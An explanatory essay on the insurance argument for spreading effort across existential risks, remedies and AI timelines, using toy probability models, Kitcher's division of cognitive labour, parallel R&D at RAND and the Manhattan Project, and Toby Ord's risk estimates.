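# Spreading humanity's bets: the insurance argument for diversifying survival strategies

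## The argument in outline

The insurance argument for diversifying survival strategies is that a civilisation whose own inventions could end it should divide its effort, rather than rely on one remedy, one forecast of what will go wrong, or one estimate of when it will happen. People have used this argument to support asteroid surveys, seed banks, underground refuges and settlements on other worlds, and more recently to support preparing for both an early and a late arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They compare such measures to household insurance, which a family buys without expecting a fire.

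The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would fare). Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify on Bostrom's account, because humanity could recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "catastrophic" for a wider class of risks, which includes both existential risks and harms on the scale of several million deaths.

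*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and argues that similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another, depending on what people can still preserve or restore. A war might interrupt civilisation for a long time if the survivors have seed stocks and technical libraries, but end it permanently if they do not. A remedy, meaning any course of action against a catastrophe, can therefore reduce either the chance of the event or the chance that its losses are permanent.

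### Why trial and error fails

People have mostly learned to manage dangers such as fires, epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by experiencing them. Because these dangers recur, people can improve their rules and habits each time and learn what to fear. Bostrom argues that this method is useless against an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Societies have to foresee such a danger and pay to prevent it before they have any proof that it is real, relying on institutions and instincts shaped by disasters from which humanity as a whole always recovered. He allows an exception for risks that also occur in milder forms, since small asteroid impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the frequency of large ones. He sees no such precedent for most of the serious risks on his list.

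Humanity has a long record of surviving natural dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that humans have existed for 200,000 years and that natural causes had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of wiping them out. The chance of lasting this long would then be (1 − 1/10,000)^200,000, or about two in a billion. A rate that high is hard to believe, so the natural risk in any one century is probably well under one per cent. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years. If they had carried a 1 in 100 chance each year of ending civilisation, the chance of reaching the present day would still be about 45 per cent. The nuclear record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk a hundred times higher than the natural rate that is hard to believe. The record for engineered pathogens is shorter still, and there is none for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

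Bostrom himself points out a problem with this reasoning. Anyone who looks back over the record must live on a planet where life survived. Even if natural disasters sterilised most Earth-like planets, the few observers who arose would see no such disaster in their past, and would be wrong to conclude that they were safe. He leaves open how much this weakens the inference. He instead bases his claim that the gravest risks are technological on reviewing the known dangers one by one. The ranking is his own judgement, as is his view that it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25 per cent.

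Giving up technology is no way out, on his definition, because a permanent halt to development would itself be a drastic loss of potential. (Someone content with a simpler world for ever would not count that as a catastrophe, and need not accept the point.)

### The premises

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Nobody knows which danger will strike, which remedy would work against it, or when it will come.
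2. Nobody can undo the loss.
3. Society can afford several efforts at once.
4. The efforts would fail for at least partly different reasons.
5. So society should spread its effort.

Few people would deny that we are at least partly ignorant of the risks we face. Each of Bostrom's lists of existential risks includes an entry for something unforeseen, and he counts the first atomic test among past risks because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but the decision had to rest on what people knew in 1945. A critic can accept all this and still think one danger is so much more likely than the others that most of the money should go toward addressing it. Extinction is irreversible by definition, but whether a nuclear war or a collapse of industry would be irreversible is an open factual question.

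Affordability is more seriously in dispute. Scientific American's *The Survival of Humanity* offers fourteen measures for consideration, from grain reserves and asteroid deflection to a staffed underground refuge, and its author thinks many would cost little compared with the world's output. He would set priorities by multiplying the extent of the harm by its risk and dividing by the cost of effective prevention. If the harm is astronomical in every case, the order depends on likelihood and cost. A budget that followed this order strictly would go entirely to the first measure until the next became a better buy, usually because each further unit of effort on the first achieved less than the one before. Bostrom, who favours cheap measures against the lesser risks, also insists on setting priorities. He thought that in 2002 a million dollars would have made a vast difference to research on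 existential risk but a negligible one to work for world peace.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) puts the burden of proof on those who would concentrate resources on one approach. It considers the objection that human frailty is the real problem, so resources should go to addressing that instead of to research on doomsday scenarios. It replies that a full defence of this view has to show why society should not work on more than one approach at once. This is a fair reply to anyone who names a single problem without giving such a reason, but a tight budget is that kind of reason.

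The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that the efforts fail for partly different reasons. Suppose that each of three remedies, fully funded, has an even chance of failing. If their failures are independent, all three fail one time in eight. If all three succeed or fail because of a single shared assumption, they fail together half the time, and the money spent on two of them adds no protection. Cost also matters. If dividing one budget three ways raises each remedy's chance of failure to 80 per cent, the chance that all three fail is 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) even if their failures are independent. That is slightly worse than the 50 per cent chance of failure from fully funding one.

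The list also assumes that no remedy makes matters worse. In *Dark Skies*, Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that expansion into space would lower humanity's chances of survival, according to Roy's (2020) review of the same title. Roy is unsympathetic to the book but thinks it raises some good questions. Superintelligence poses the same problem more sharply. Bostrom placed it among the leading threats but also wanted it early, because it could help with the others. If a remedy brings dangers of its own, adding it may leave everyone less safe, however different it is from the rest.

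### What to spread, and who should spread it

A society can spread its effort across risks, remedies or dates independently. A government that pays for asteroid surveys, disease monitoring and nuclear arms control is addressing several risks, but may still rely on one remedy for each. A government that worked only on preventing or containing engineered pandemics could still try several remedies, such as controls on publishing the genomes of deadly viruses, faster vaccine production and rehearsed quarantine. A single remedy can also protect against many risks, as a food reserve does.

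Most of the writing about spreading bets across dates concerns AI. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which machines take over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth most if the date is early. Outreach to school and college students is worth much more if the date is late, because the students need time to become researchers or officials. Some work is useful in every case, because a research community that forms around the early date can turn to other problems if machines have not taken over by then. But some work meant for the late date has to start early, so a plan for any single year neglects something.

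In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes humanity's portfolio, meaning everyone's efforts combined, from one person's contribution to it. The portfolio can be well diversified even if each person specialises narrowly. But if every donor reasons alone and picks the same best project, it becomes concentrated without anyone intending it. A sensible donor therefore looks at what others fund and neglect, rather than dividing their own money in the proportions that would suit the world as a whole. The best contribution also depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should favour early dates when they work against an AI takeover, while funders may do more good in the 2035 case, because large sums take time to spend well.

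Nobody is responsible for diversifying humanity's survival strategies. Bostrom describes protection against existential risk as a global public good, which markets may undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, adds a less familiar reason for neglect. People who care about their descendants can hedge against their own deaths by having children, but extinction removes the descendants too. In the paper's model, a higher risk of extinction makes people value the future less, which weakens their incentive to pay for prevention just as the danger grows. This is a theoretical result, which the paper offers as an explanation of real-world underinvestment. If it is right, a society cannot rely on alarm alone to produce the spending that the insurance argument calls for.

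### Diversification, hedging and insurance

Writers on survival often use "diversification", "hedging" and "insurance" interchangeably, but in everyday life the words describe different things. A saver diversifies when she buys shares in many companies so that no single bankruptcy ruins her. A traveller hedges when he takes an earlier train to a job interview, accepting a likely hour's wait so that he still gets there if the line breaks down. A homeowner is insured when she pays a yearly premium to a company that will pay for rebuilding after a fire.

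Hedging means accepting a worse result in the more likely cases to do better in a case that would otherwise go badly. It doesn't require a variety of strategies, since simply taking an earlier train can be a hedge against delays. Ord recommends hedging on AI. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should give early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AI came early. In his essay for Forethought, he also worries that people already working on AI risk may have hedged so far that they are betting on an early date.

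Insurance in the strict sense requires someone outside the disaster to pay and someone who survives it to collect. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there is no chance of being paid whether the bet is won or lost. An insurance policy against extinction would be equally worthless. The "existence insurance" that Scientific American's contributor would add to health and car insurance is a programme of prevention and preparation. Economists call spending that makes a loss less likely self-protection and spending that makes a loss smaller self-insurance, and their results for the two differ.

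### From space colonies to AI

The comparison with insurance took hold during the Cold War among people who wanted to settle space. *Optimized O'Neill/Glaser Model for Human Population of Space*, a paper in NASA's archive, summarizes the reasoning that, with the hydrogen bomb, technological power had grown too large for a species with a single habitat. Louis Halle, a former State Department official who became a professor in Geneva, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980 that settlements in space would keep humanity safe if nuclear war came. The idea was at least a decade old by then, though he sometimes gets the credit for it. As Avery Review's *Securing Adjustable Climate* recounts, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed "isolated city states floating in the void" in 1969 as an answer to nuclear extinction, and in May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that another physicist, Gerald Feinberg,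 thought space colonies would provide insurance for the human race. Feinberg was speaking at a meeting about the plans of Gerard O'Neill, who had wider aims. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) emphasized room to grow, clean industry and small self-sufficient communities. A contributor to L5 News (1977), a magazine for enthusiasts of space settlement, preferred Mars, which would give "our life system a little more insurance" in case the Earth's ecology failed.

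These proposals would spread humanity across different places, and most were meant mainly to guard against nuclear war. The case for space settlement has lasted, and Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* cites Elon Musk, the former NASA head Michael Griffin and Stephen Hawking as making it. Bostrom's 2002 survey added to the list of dangers, and the recent literature on AI has added the question of when a danger might arrive. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He wanted governments to hedge against early arrival while also starting on treaties and institutions that may take many years to build.

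## The case for spreading effort across risks and remedies

People usually diversify their savings because they are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. A civilisation can have good reason to spread its effort against extinction even if it is risk-neutral and judges plans only by their average outcome. If survival and extinction are the only outcomes that matter, every plan is a gamble between the same two results, so cautious and reckless people alike should choose the plan with the best chance of survival. They should therefore divide their effort whenever doing so raises that chance. Two small models show when it does, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of any real danger.

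### Two remedies for one danger

Suppose a civilisation faces a single danger and has 10 units of effort to spend on two remedies, either of which would avert the danger if it succeeded. Each remedy has a probability q of being unworkable, however much effort it receives. A remedy that receives x units succeeds with probability (1 − q)(1 − e^(−x/5)). The second bracket represents diminishing returns. If a remedy is workable, the first 5 units give it a 63.2 per cent chance of success, and the next 5 raise this only to 86.5 per cent.

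If there are no dead ends (q = 0), the civilisation's chance of survival is the same however it divides its effort. Putting all 10 units into one remedy gives an 86.5 per cent chance of survival. With 5 units in each of two remedies, each fails 36.8 per cent of the time and both fail 13.5 per cent of the time, so the chance of survival is still 86.5 per cent. Because every unit removes about 18 per cent of the remaining chance of failure, whichever remedy receives it, diminishing returns alone are no reason to add a second remedy.

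Now suppose that each remedy has a 30 per cent chance of being a dead end, independently of the other. Concentrating gives a 60.5 per cent chance of survival and splitting gives 68.9 per cent. The division of effort doesn't matter in the 49 per cent of cases where both remedies can work, or in the 9 per cent where neither can. In 21 per cent of cases, only the remedy that the concentrating civilisation chose can work, and splitting lowers the chance of success from 86.5 to 63.2 per cent. In the remaining 21 per cent, only the other remedy can work, and splitting raises the chance from zero to 63.2 per cent. This gain is much larger than the loss when only the chosen remedy can work.

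So the benefit of spreading comes entirely from not knowing which remedy can work. It equals about 0.4 × q(1 − q), which peaks at ten percentage points when a remedy has an even chance of being a dead end and falls to zero as people become sure either way. It is also zero if the two remedies are always dead ends together. Identifying the dead ends in advance would help more than spreading. A civilisation that could do so, and put all 10 units into a remedy that could work, would survive 78.7 per cent of the time.

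### Two dangers at once

The arithmetic changes when a civilisation has to survive several dangers. Suppose that each danger would cause extinction with probability r if nobody acted, and that x units of effort reduce this to r × e^(−x/5). If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of (1 − r e^(−x/5)) for each danger. With two dangers of 20 per cent each, the chance of survival is 64 per cent without any effort. Devoting all 10 units to one danger raises it to 77.8 per cent, and splitting them evenly raises it to 85.8 per cent.

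Diminishing returns alone justify spreading effort here, even though every remedy is known to work. The first unit of effort spent on a danger lowers its risk from 20 to 16.4 per cent, while the tenth lowers it only from 3.3 to 2.7 per cent. A civilisation that puts all its effort into one danger gets these small late reductions while the other, which could also kill everyone, stays at 20 per cent.

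Effort should move from one danger to another until the last unit on each adds the same amount to the chance of survival. Economists call this the rule of equal marginal returns. In this model, if all dangers respond equally well to effort, the next unit should always go to the one with the largest remaining risk. Equal dangers therefore get equal shares, while a danger much larger than the rest may get the whole budget.

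The model also gives a rough way to value general safeguards such as food reserves. Against two equal dangers, putting all effort into a general safeguard works as well as splitting specialised effort evenly if each unit of the safeguard is half as effective against each danger as a unit of specialised effort. If each unit is equally effective, 10 units raise the chance of survival to 94.7 per cent. A civilisation that knew of such a safeguard could concentrate all its effort on that one remedy and still be protected against both dangers.

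### Prevention, response and resilience

A civilisation can also spread its effort across the stages of a single catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes a defence for each stage. Prevention stops the catastrophe from starting, response contains it before it becomes global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Against an engineered pandemic, for example, laboratory safeguards would count as prevention, quarantine and rapid vaccination as response, and an isolated population that could later rebuild as resilience.

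Humanity goes extinct only if prevention, response and resilience all fail. The probability of extinction is therefore the chance that prevention fails, multiplied by the chance that response fails once prevention has, multiplied by the chance that resilience fails once the other two have. If these chances are 20, 50 and 10 per cent, the probability of extinction is 1 per cent. *Defense in depth*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, applies this to budgets, noting that halving the chance of failure at any one defence halves the total risk, however large or small that chance was.

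A planner should therefore compare the proportional reductions in total risk that the next unit of money can buy and choose the largest, which may not be in the layer most likely to fail. In the example, response is the weakest layer. If a given sum cut its chance of failure by five percentage points, from 50 to 45 per cent, the total risk would fall by a tenth, whereas using the same sum to cut the chance that resilience fails from 10 to 5 per cent would halve the total risk.

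The rule alone does not favour an even spread. Any one layer is enough to avert extinction, so layers behave like the alternative remedies in the two-remedies model. If each unit of effort cut the chance of failure by the same proportion wherever it went, the division would not matter. The case for funding all three layers depends on proportional reductions becoming harder as a layer improves, or on the possibility that a layer is useless against the danger that arrives. Prevention is especially likely to be useless, because nobody can write laboratory rules for an unforeseen technology, while stored food might still help the survivors. A very fast catastrophe might leave no time for a response. Spending on several layers gives some protection against being wrong about what kind of catastrophe will come.

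### Dividing intellectual effort

Researchers trying to invent remedies have to decide how many of them should work on each idea. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, introduces this problem with a fable about eighteenth-century chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the old phlogiston theory by 51 to 49. At noon Antoine Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the odds, and as soon as the news spreads, every rational chemist in Europe switches to his new chemistry. Each has good grounds for switching, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because, with the evidence so close, some chemists should have been working on each theory.

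In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having this stubborn minority, even if each of them was making a poor bet given the evidence at the time.

In Kitcher's model, a group of chemists can choose between two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. A method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people raise its chance of success toward p. This is the same formula as in the two-remedies model, with p in place of 1 − q. Kitcher shows that N chemists should split between the methods if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than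 kN, where p₁ is the value of p for the better method and p₂ for the other. Splitting therefore makes most sense when there are many chemists, when extra people quickly improve a method's chances, or when neither method is much more promising than the other. With ten chemists and k = 1/5, all ten should work on the better method only if it is more than 7.4 times as promising as the other.

Suppose that p is 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other. If all ten chemists use the better method, they have a 51.9 per cent chance of success. If three of them switch to the worse one, the chance rises to 58.7 per cent. These figures assume that the two methods never both succeed, a simplification Kitcher makes to keep the algebra short. This favours diversification, because the second method can succeed only in cases where the first has failed. If the methods' prospects are independent instead, the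 best division is eight to two, which gives 53.0 per cent, barely better than concentrating. Kitcher is right that the conclusion holds without the simplification, but with these numbers most of the benefit disappears.

Chemists who care only about the truth will each choose the method most likely to succeed, so they will all use the better one. Kitcher compares them with chemists who only want to win a prize, and who share the chance of winning equally with everyone using the same method. These chemists have a reason to leave a crowded method for an empty one. With the numbers above, the first to switch would raise her chance of the prize from 5.2 to 5.4 per cent, but a second would gain nothing by following her. The group would settle with nine chemists on the better method and one on the other and, on Kitcher's simplification, have a 55.5 per cent chance of success. That is better than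 the truth-seeking chemists would manage, but not as good as the best division.

Researchers who work on catastrophe also compete for credit, so the same mechanism may help to spread them out. It is less likely to help with remedies, since few people can expect a prize for a food reserve that is never needed. And where people copy whoever is doing best, they may converge too soon. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, which describes a computer simulation of scientists exploring unknown research approaches, reports that groups made up entirely of followers did less well than scientists who ignored one another's discoveries. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members each copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available, because the random choice kept several approaches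 in use for longer. Donors who all fund the current favourite may also be converging too soon.

Kitcher also identifies a drawback of keeping options open. If one of two theories is true, a community that divides between them may spend years without settling the matter, while one that backs the true theory from the start gets more done. In his simplest version, dividing is better if p × u₂ is greater than d × u₁, where d is the difference between the theories' probabilities. Here p is the chance that the true theory, given enough people, overcomes its current problems, and u₂ is the value of settling the question by pursuing both. The larger value u₁ is the gain from having had everyone on the true theory throughout, and also the loss from having had everyone on the false one. For theories at 51 and 49 per cent, d is only 0.02, and dividing is almost always worthwhile. At 80 and 20 per cent,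 d is 0.6, and a community might reasonably commit itself to the more probable theory.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think that the study of existential risk has become too uniform. In their account, its most influential works share a "techno-utopian" outlook, which combines the hope of improving on human biology, the aim of maximising total well-being, and a strong priority for the distant future. They add that the field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and depends heavily on very rich donors. They want researchers with different values and professional backgrounds to join it, and they want risk analysts to borrow methods from climate science and disaster planning. They also propose that citizens' assemblies should debate the policies researchers recommend, since ordinary people will bear the risk.

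They object to studying hazards one at a time and asking whether any could kill everyone, because real hazards interact with each other and with weaknesses in society. Their example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The scheme may not look like a global threat, but if a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption stopped it for a long time, the warming it had been masking would return very quickly, on top of the original disaster. The two-dangers model leaves out such combinations because it multiplies separate survival chances. The remedy is to spend more on fixing weaknesses that would make many disasters worse, as one would fund a general safeguard.

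Cremer and Kemp also think that shared assumptions have kept the field from considering some remedies. Most of the field believes that new technology is the main source of danger, so one would expect much research into how to stop particular technologies. But they find that leading authors tend to dismiss this as impossible or undesirable and to recommend developing protective technologies first. As a counterexample, they cite weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. This success is enough to justify some work on bans and moratoriums alongside other approaches, though it does not show that governments could restrain a technology with greater military or commercial value.

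Cremer and Kemp's general case for variety needs more care. It relies partly on work by Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse one whose members are individually better. Kitcher's chemists benefit from dividing their effort because anyone can recognise the right structure once somebody has found it. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in the same way, so a field with ten methods may just produce ten different answers. Even in Kitcher's model, a method with almost no chance of being right deserves no one's time. Cremer and Kemp accept something close to this, since they suggest a plausibility test to stop highly improbable scenarios from using up the field's attention.

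### Testing remedies side by side

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied a more practical version of the problem. The Air Force wanted weapons that nobody yet knew how to build, and officials disliked paying several contractors for what looked like the same job. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that funding several contractors could be the most efficient policy in the early, cheap stages of a project. He thought the case was clearest when the Air Force sought a large technical advance, the best design was very uncertain, and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

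In a 1961 paper he gave a worked example, which Scherer sets out and corrects in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). A prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60 per cent chance of being a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. An Air Force that builds one prototype can expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. If it builds two and develops the better one, it can expect to spend $88 million and wait 50.8 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself because it makes the Air Force much less likely to end up developing a poor design. If each month of delay costs a further $1 million, three prototypes are best.

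Scherer pointed out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Suppose that the Air Force builds a single prototype, drops it if the design is poor, and starts again, up to three times. Its expected cost falls to $80.4 million, which is less than any number of simultaneous prototypes would cost, but its expected wait rises to 65.7 months. The benefit of trying remedies in parallel is therefore mainly that it saves time. In his own simulations, he found that spreading trials over two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, and that further rounds added little. He also found that it is worth trying more approaches when success is more valuable and when each approach is less likely to succeed, although the benefit is smaller if the approaches resemble one another.

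Trying one remedy at a time is cheaper only if people can tell that a remedy has failed before they need it. Engineers can test a vaccine, or practise deflecting a harmless asteroid, and move on to something else if it doesn't work. Nobody can fully test whether a refuge would restart civilisation. If a remedy like that fails, there may be no chance to try another, so a society that wants an alternative has to have it ready when the disaster comes. The same is true if the danger may arrive before people could finish testing remedies one by one.

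The best-known example of parallel research is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its managers had very little knowledge to work with. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the project's director, asked his scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for each bomb, and they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

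*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts how the leaders of the atomic bomb project simultaneously backed several methods of producing material for a bomb. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, wrote in the spring of 1942 that five methods looked equally promising, and that discarding some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The main methods turned out very differently.

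| Route | What it delivered |
|---|---|
| Uranium by centrifuge | Nothing during the war. Officials cancelled the plant in November 1942, although poorer countries later came to prefer this method. |
| Uranium by thermal diffusion | Slightly enriched uranium from early 1945. The project had passed over this method at the start and added it in 1944. |
| Uranium by gaseous diffusion | Too little enrichment by spring 1944, but a useful middle stage of production in 1945. |
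| Uranium by electromagnetic separation | Also too little by spring 1944. It later supplied the final stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. |
| Plutonium from reactors | The material for the test explosion of July 1945 and the Nagasaki bomb, once a new bomb design was ready. |

By the summer of 1944 the strategy seemed to have failed. The project had a design for a uranium bomb, but none of its methods of enriching uranium was working well enough to supply it. Plutonium was available, but samples from a reactor showed that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples. A bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another, like a shell from a gun, would therefore go off too early and fizzle, which left the project without a design for a plutonium bomb.

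The project recovered on both the plutonium and uranium sides because its managers still had other approaches to try. A small group at Los Alamos had been studying implosion, which uses conventional explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, as a backup to the gun. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised all of it around implosion within two weeks. For uranium, he suggested that thermal diffusion could supply slightly enriched material to the other plants. By 1945 the three processes were working in sequence, each starting with what the last had produced. Lenfle emphasises that the managers moved people between approaches, combined methods that had been competing, and added one that they had earlier rejected, rather than only choosing a winner from their original list.

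The Manhattan Project supports keeping alternatives alive under great uncertainty. It also shows that the benefits can be larger than a simple model would predict, because the model doesn't allow two inadequate remedies to combine into an adequate one. It is weaker evidence for dividing a fixed budget. The project had almost unlimited resources, so its leaders did not have to cut funding for one method to support another. It is also famous because it succeeded, and a fair test would include parallel projects that failed. Its managers had authority over every route and could order three rival plants to cooperate, but no one has that authority over humanity's efforts to survive. The separate uranium processes could be combined only because each produced uranium, at different levels of enrichment, and there is no reason to expect an asteroid survey and a vaccine programme to combine in the same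 way.

### Too little for each remedy

Critics of diversification worry that a society that spreads its effort across many projects will do none of them well. A half-built vaccine factory makes no vaccine, and a refuge with a month of food is of little use in a disaster that lasts for years. Both models at the start of this section rest on the opposite assumption, that the first unit of effort on anything is the most productive.

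Kitcher also considers this possibility. In his alternative version, a method achieves little until it has a critical mass of people, then improves rapidly, and finally levels off. The two-remedies model can use the same curve. Suppose that a remedy needs 5 units to reach its full effect, that 2.5 units achieve half of the effect, and that smaller amounts achieve disproportionately little. Each remedy still has an independent 30 per cent chance of being a dead end, and the civilisation still has 10 units. The table compares the chance that at least one remedy succeeds under each assumption.

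| Number of remedies | Units for each | First units most productive | Critical mass needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60.5% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 68.9% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 71.3% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 74.3% | 53.0% |

If the first units of effort are the most productive, spreading effort across more remedies always helps, although adding the second remedy brings more than half of the benefit. If a remedy needs a critical mass, two well-funded remedies are far better than one, but ten underfunded ones are worse than either. The objection is therefore a good reason not to try every remedy, but a poor reason not to try a second. RAND's researchers similarly thought that parallel trials of weapons were worth much less beyond three or four.

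The strength of the objection depends on how large the critical mass is relative to the budget. In this example, splitting the budget between two remedies is better than funding one until each remedy needs a little over 8 of the 10 units to take full effect. If each needs 20 units, more than the whole budget, concentrating gives a 35 per cent chance of success and splitting gives 21 per cent. A small charity may well be in that position while the world as a whole is not.

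Critical mass also makes it harder for a community to correct itself. If everyone works on the same method, one person who switches to another achieves almost nothing alone, so nobody switches, even though the community would be better off if a tenth of them did. Kitcher's solution is the laboratory, whose director can move a whole team to another method. A large funder can do the same for a neglected remedy by paying for an entire group at once instead of making many small grants. Another solution is Nelson's advice to run projects in parallel while they are still cheap, because a society can afford to design and test a dozen remedies even if it can afford to build only two.

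## The case for concentrating on the largest risk

In the two-dangers model, an even split was best because the two dangers were equally large. If one danger is much larger than the other, the same model implies that concentrating on the larger one is better.

### One large danger and one small one

Suppose that the two dangers carry risks of 30 and 1 per cent, and that the civilisation again has 10 units of effort, each of which removes about 18 per cent of whatever risk remains. Its chance of survival is 69.3 per cent if it does nothing, 88.6 per cent if it splits its effort evenly, and 95.0 per cent if it puts all 10 units into the larger danger. Even with diminishing returns, the tenth unit spent on the larger danger lowers its risk by 0.9 of a percentage point, compared with less than 0.2 for the first unit spent on the smaller one. The civilisation should spend 17 units on the larger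 danger, bringing it down to 1 per cent, before it spends anything on the other.

Even a perfect remedy for the smaller danger may not be worth its cost. If one unit would remove the 1 per cent risk, buying that remedy and spending the other nine units on the larger danger would leave the chance of survival almost unchanged, at 95.0 per cent. The remedy is good value only if it is very cheap. If it cost a tenth of a unit, it would raise the chance of survival to 95.9 per cent. Some measures against natural dangers may be this cheap, since astronomers can find most of the large asteroids near the Earth for very little money.

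A planner who concentrates needs a fairly good estimate of which danger is larger, though she doesn't need to be certain. If she puts all 10 units into the 1 per cent danger by mistake, the chance of survival is 69.9 per cent, hardly better than if she had done nothing. An even split gives 88.6 per cent whichever danger is larger. Concentrating is therefore better than splitting evenly only if she is at least 75 per cent sure she has picked the larger danger. She can also split unevenly. At 75 per cent confidence, her best division is about 7.5 units to 2.5, and at 90 per cent confidence, nearly everything should go to the danger she thinks is larger.

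### Estimates of the dangers

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that each of many dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* called these estimates far more comprehensive than any other single source. Ord returned to four of the dangers in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

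| Danger | Estimate in 2020 | Ord's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 | Not covered |
| Other dangers of human making, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 | Not covered |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Higher |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Lower |
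| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Not covered |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Not covered |

Ord thought the danger from climate change had fallen because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions and scientists were more confident that doubling carbon dioxide would not cause extreme warming. He thought the danger of nuclear war had risen with the invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. On AI, he saw better governance but also a race between the world's largest companies. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the total risk at about one in six.

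On the 2020 figures, a planner with 10 units to divide between AI and engineered pandemics should give about 7.7 to AI and 2.3 to pandemics, if both respond equally well to effort. Nuclear war would get nothing until the planner had spent about 40 units on the other two. Even if one unit could remove the entire existential risk from nuclear war, it would add only 0.1 of a percentage point to the chance of survival, while the tenth unit spent on AI would add 0.3. Anyone who accepts Ord's numbers and cares only about existential catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to neglect nuclear war. (Someone who also cares about a war that kills hundreds of millions of people and leaves the rest to recover has good reason not to.)

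Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could reverse the order of the top two risks, but they would not bring nuclear war into contention. If his estimate for AI is three times too high and his estimate for engineered pandemics is three times too low, the two change places. If the estimate for AI is three times too high and the one for nuclear war is three times too low, AI is still 11 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and a planner choosing only between those two should still put all 10 units into AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* doubts that anyone can be so precise about such risks, and suggests that many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

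The same response notes that the estimates measure how large a danger is, not how much anyone can do about it. It also highlights the "unforeseen" and "other" rows of the table, which together come to more than half the figure for AI, and recommends broader efforts to address them, such as research into priorities and better decision-making in institutions. Someone who takes Ord's numbers literally should therefore concentrate on AI but also spend a good deal on general safeguards.

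More recent estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 covers a century, which is about 1 per cent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Combining Hubinger's estimate for AI with Ord's for engineered pandemics makes AI about thirty times as dangerous over the next decade. In that case, pandemics should get none of the 10 units.

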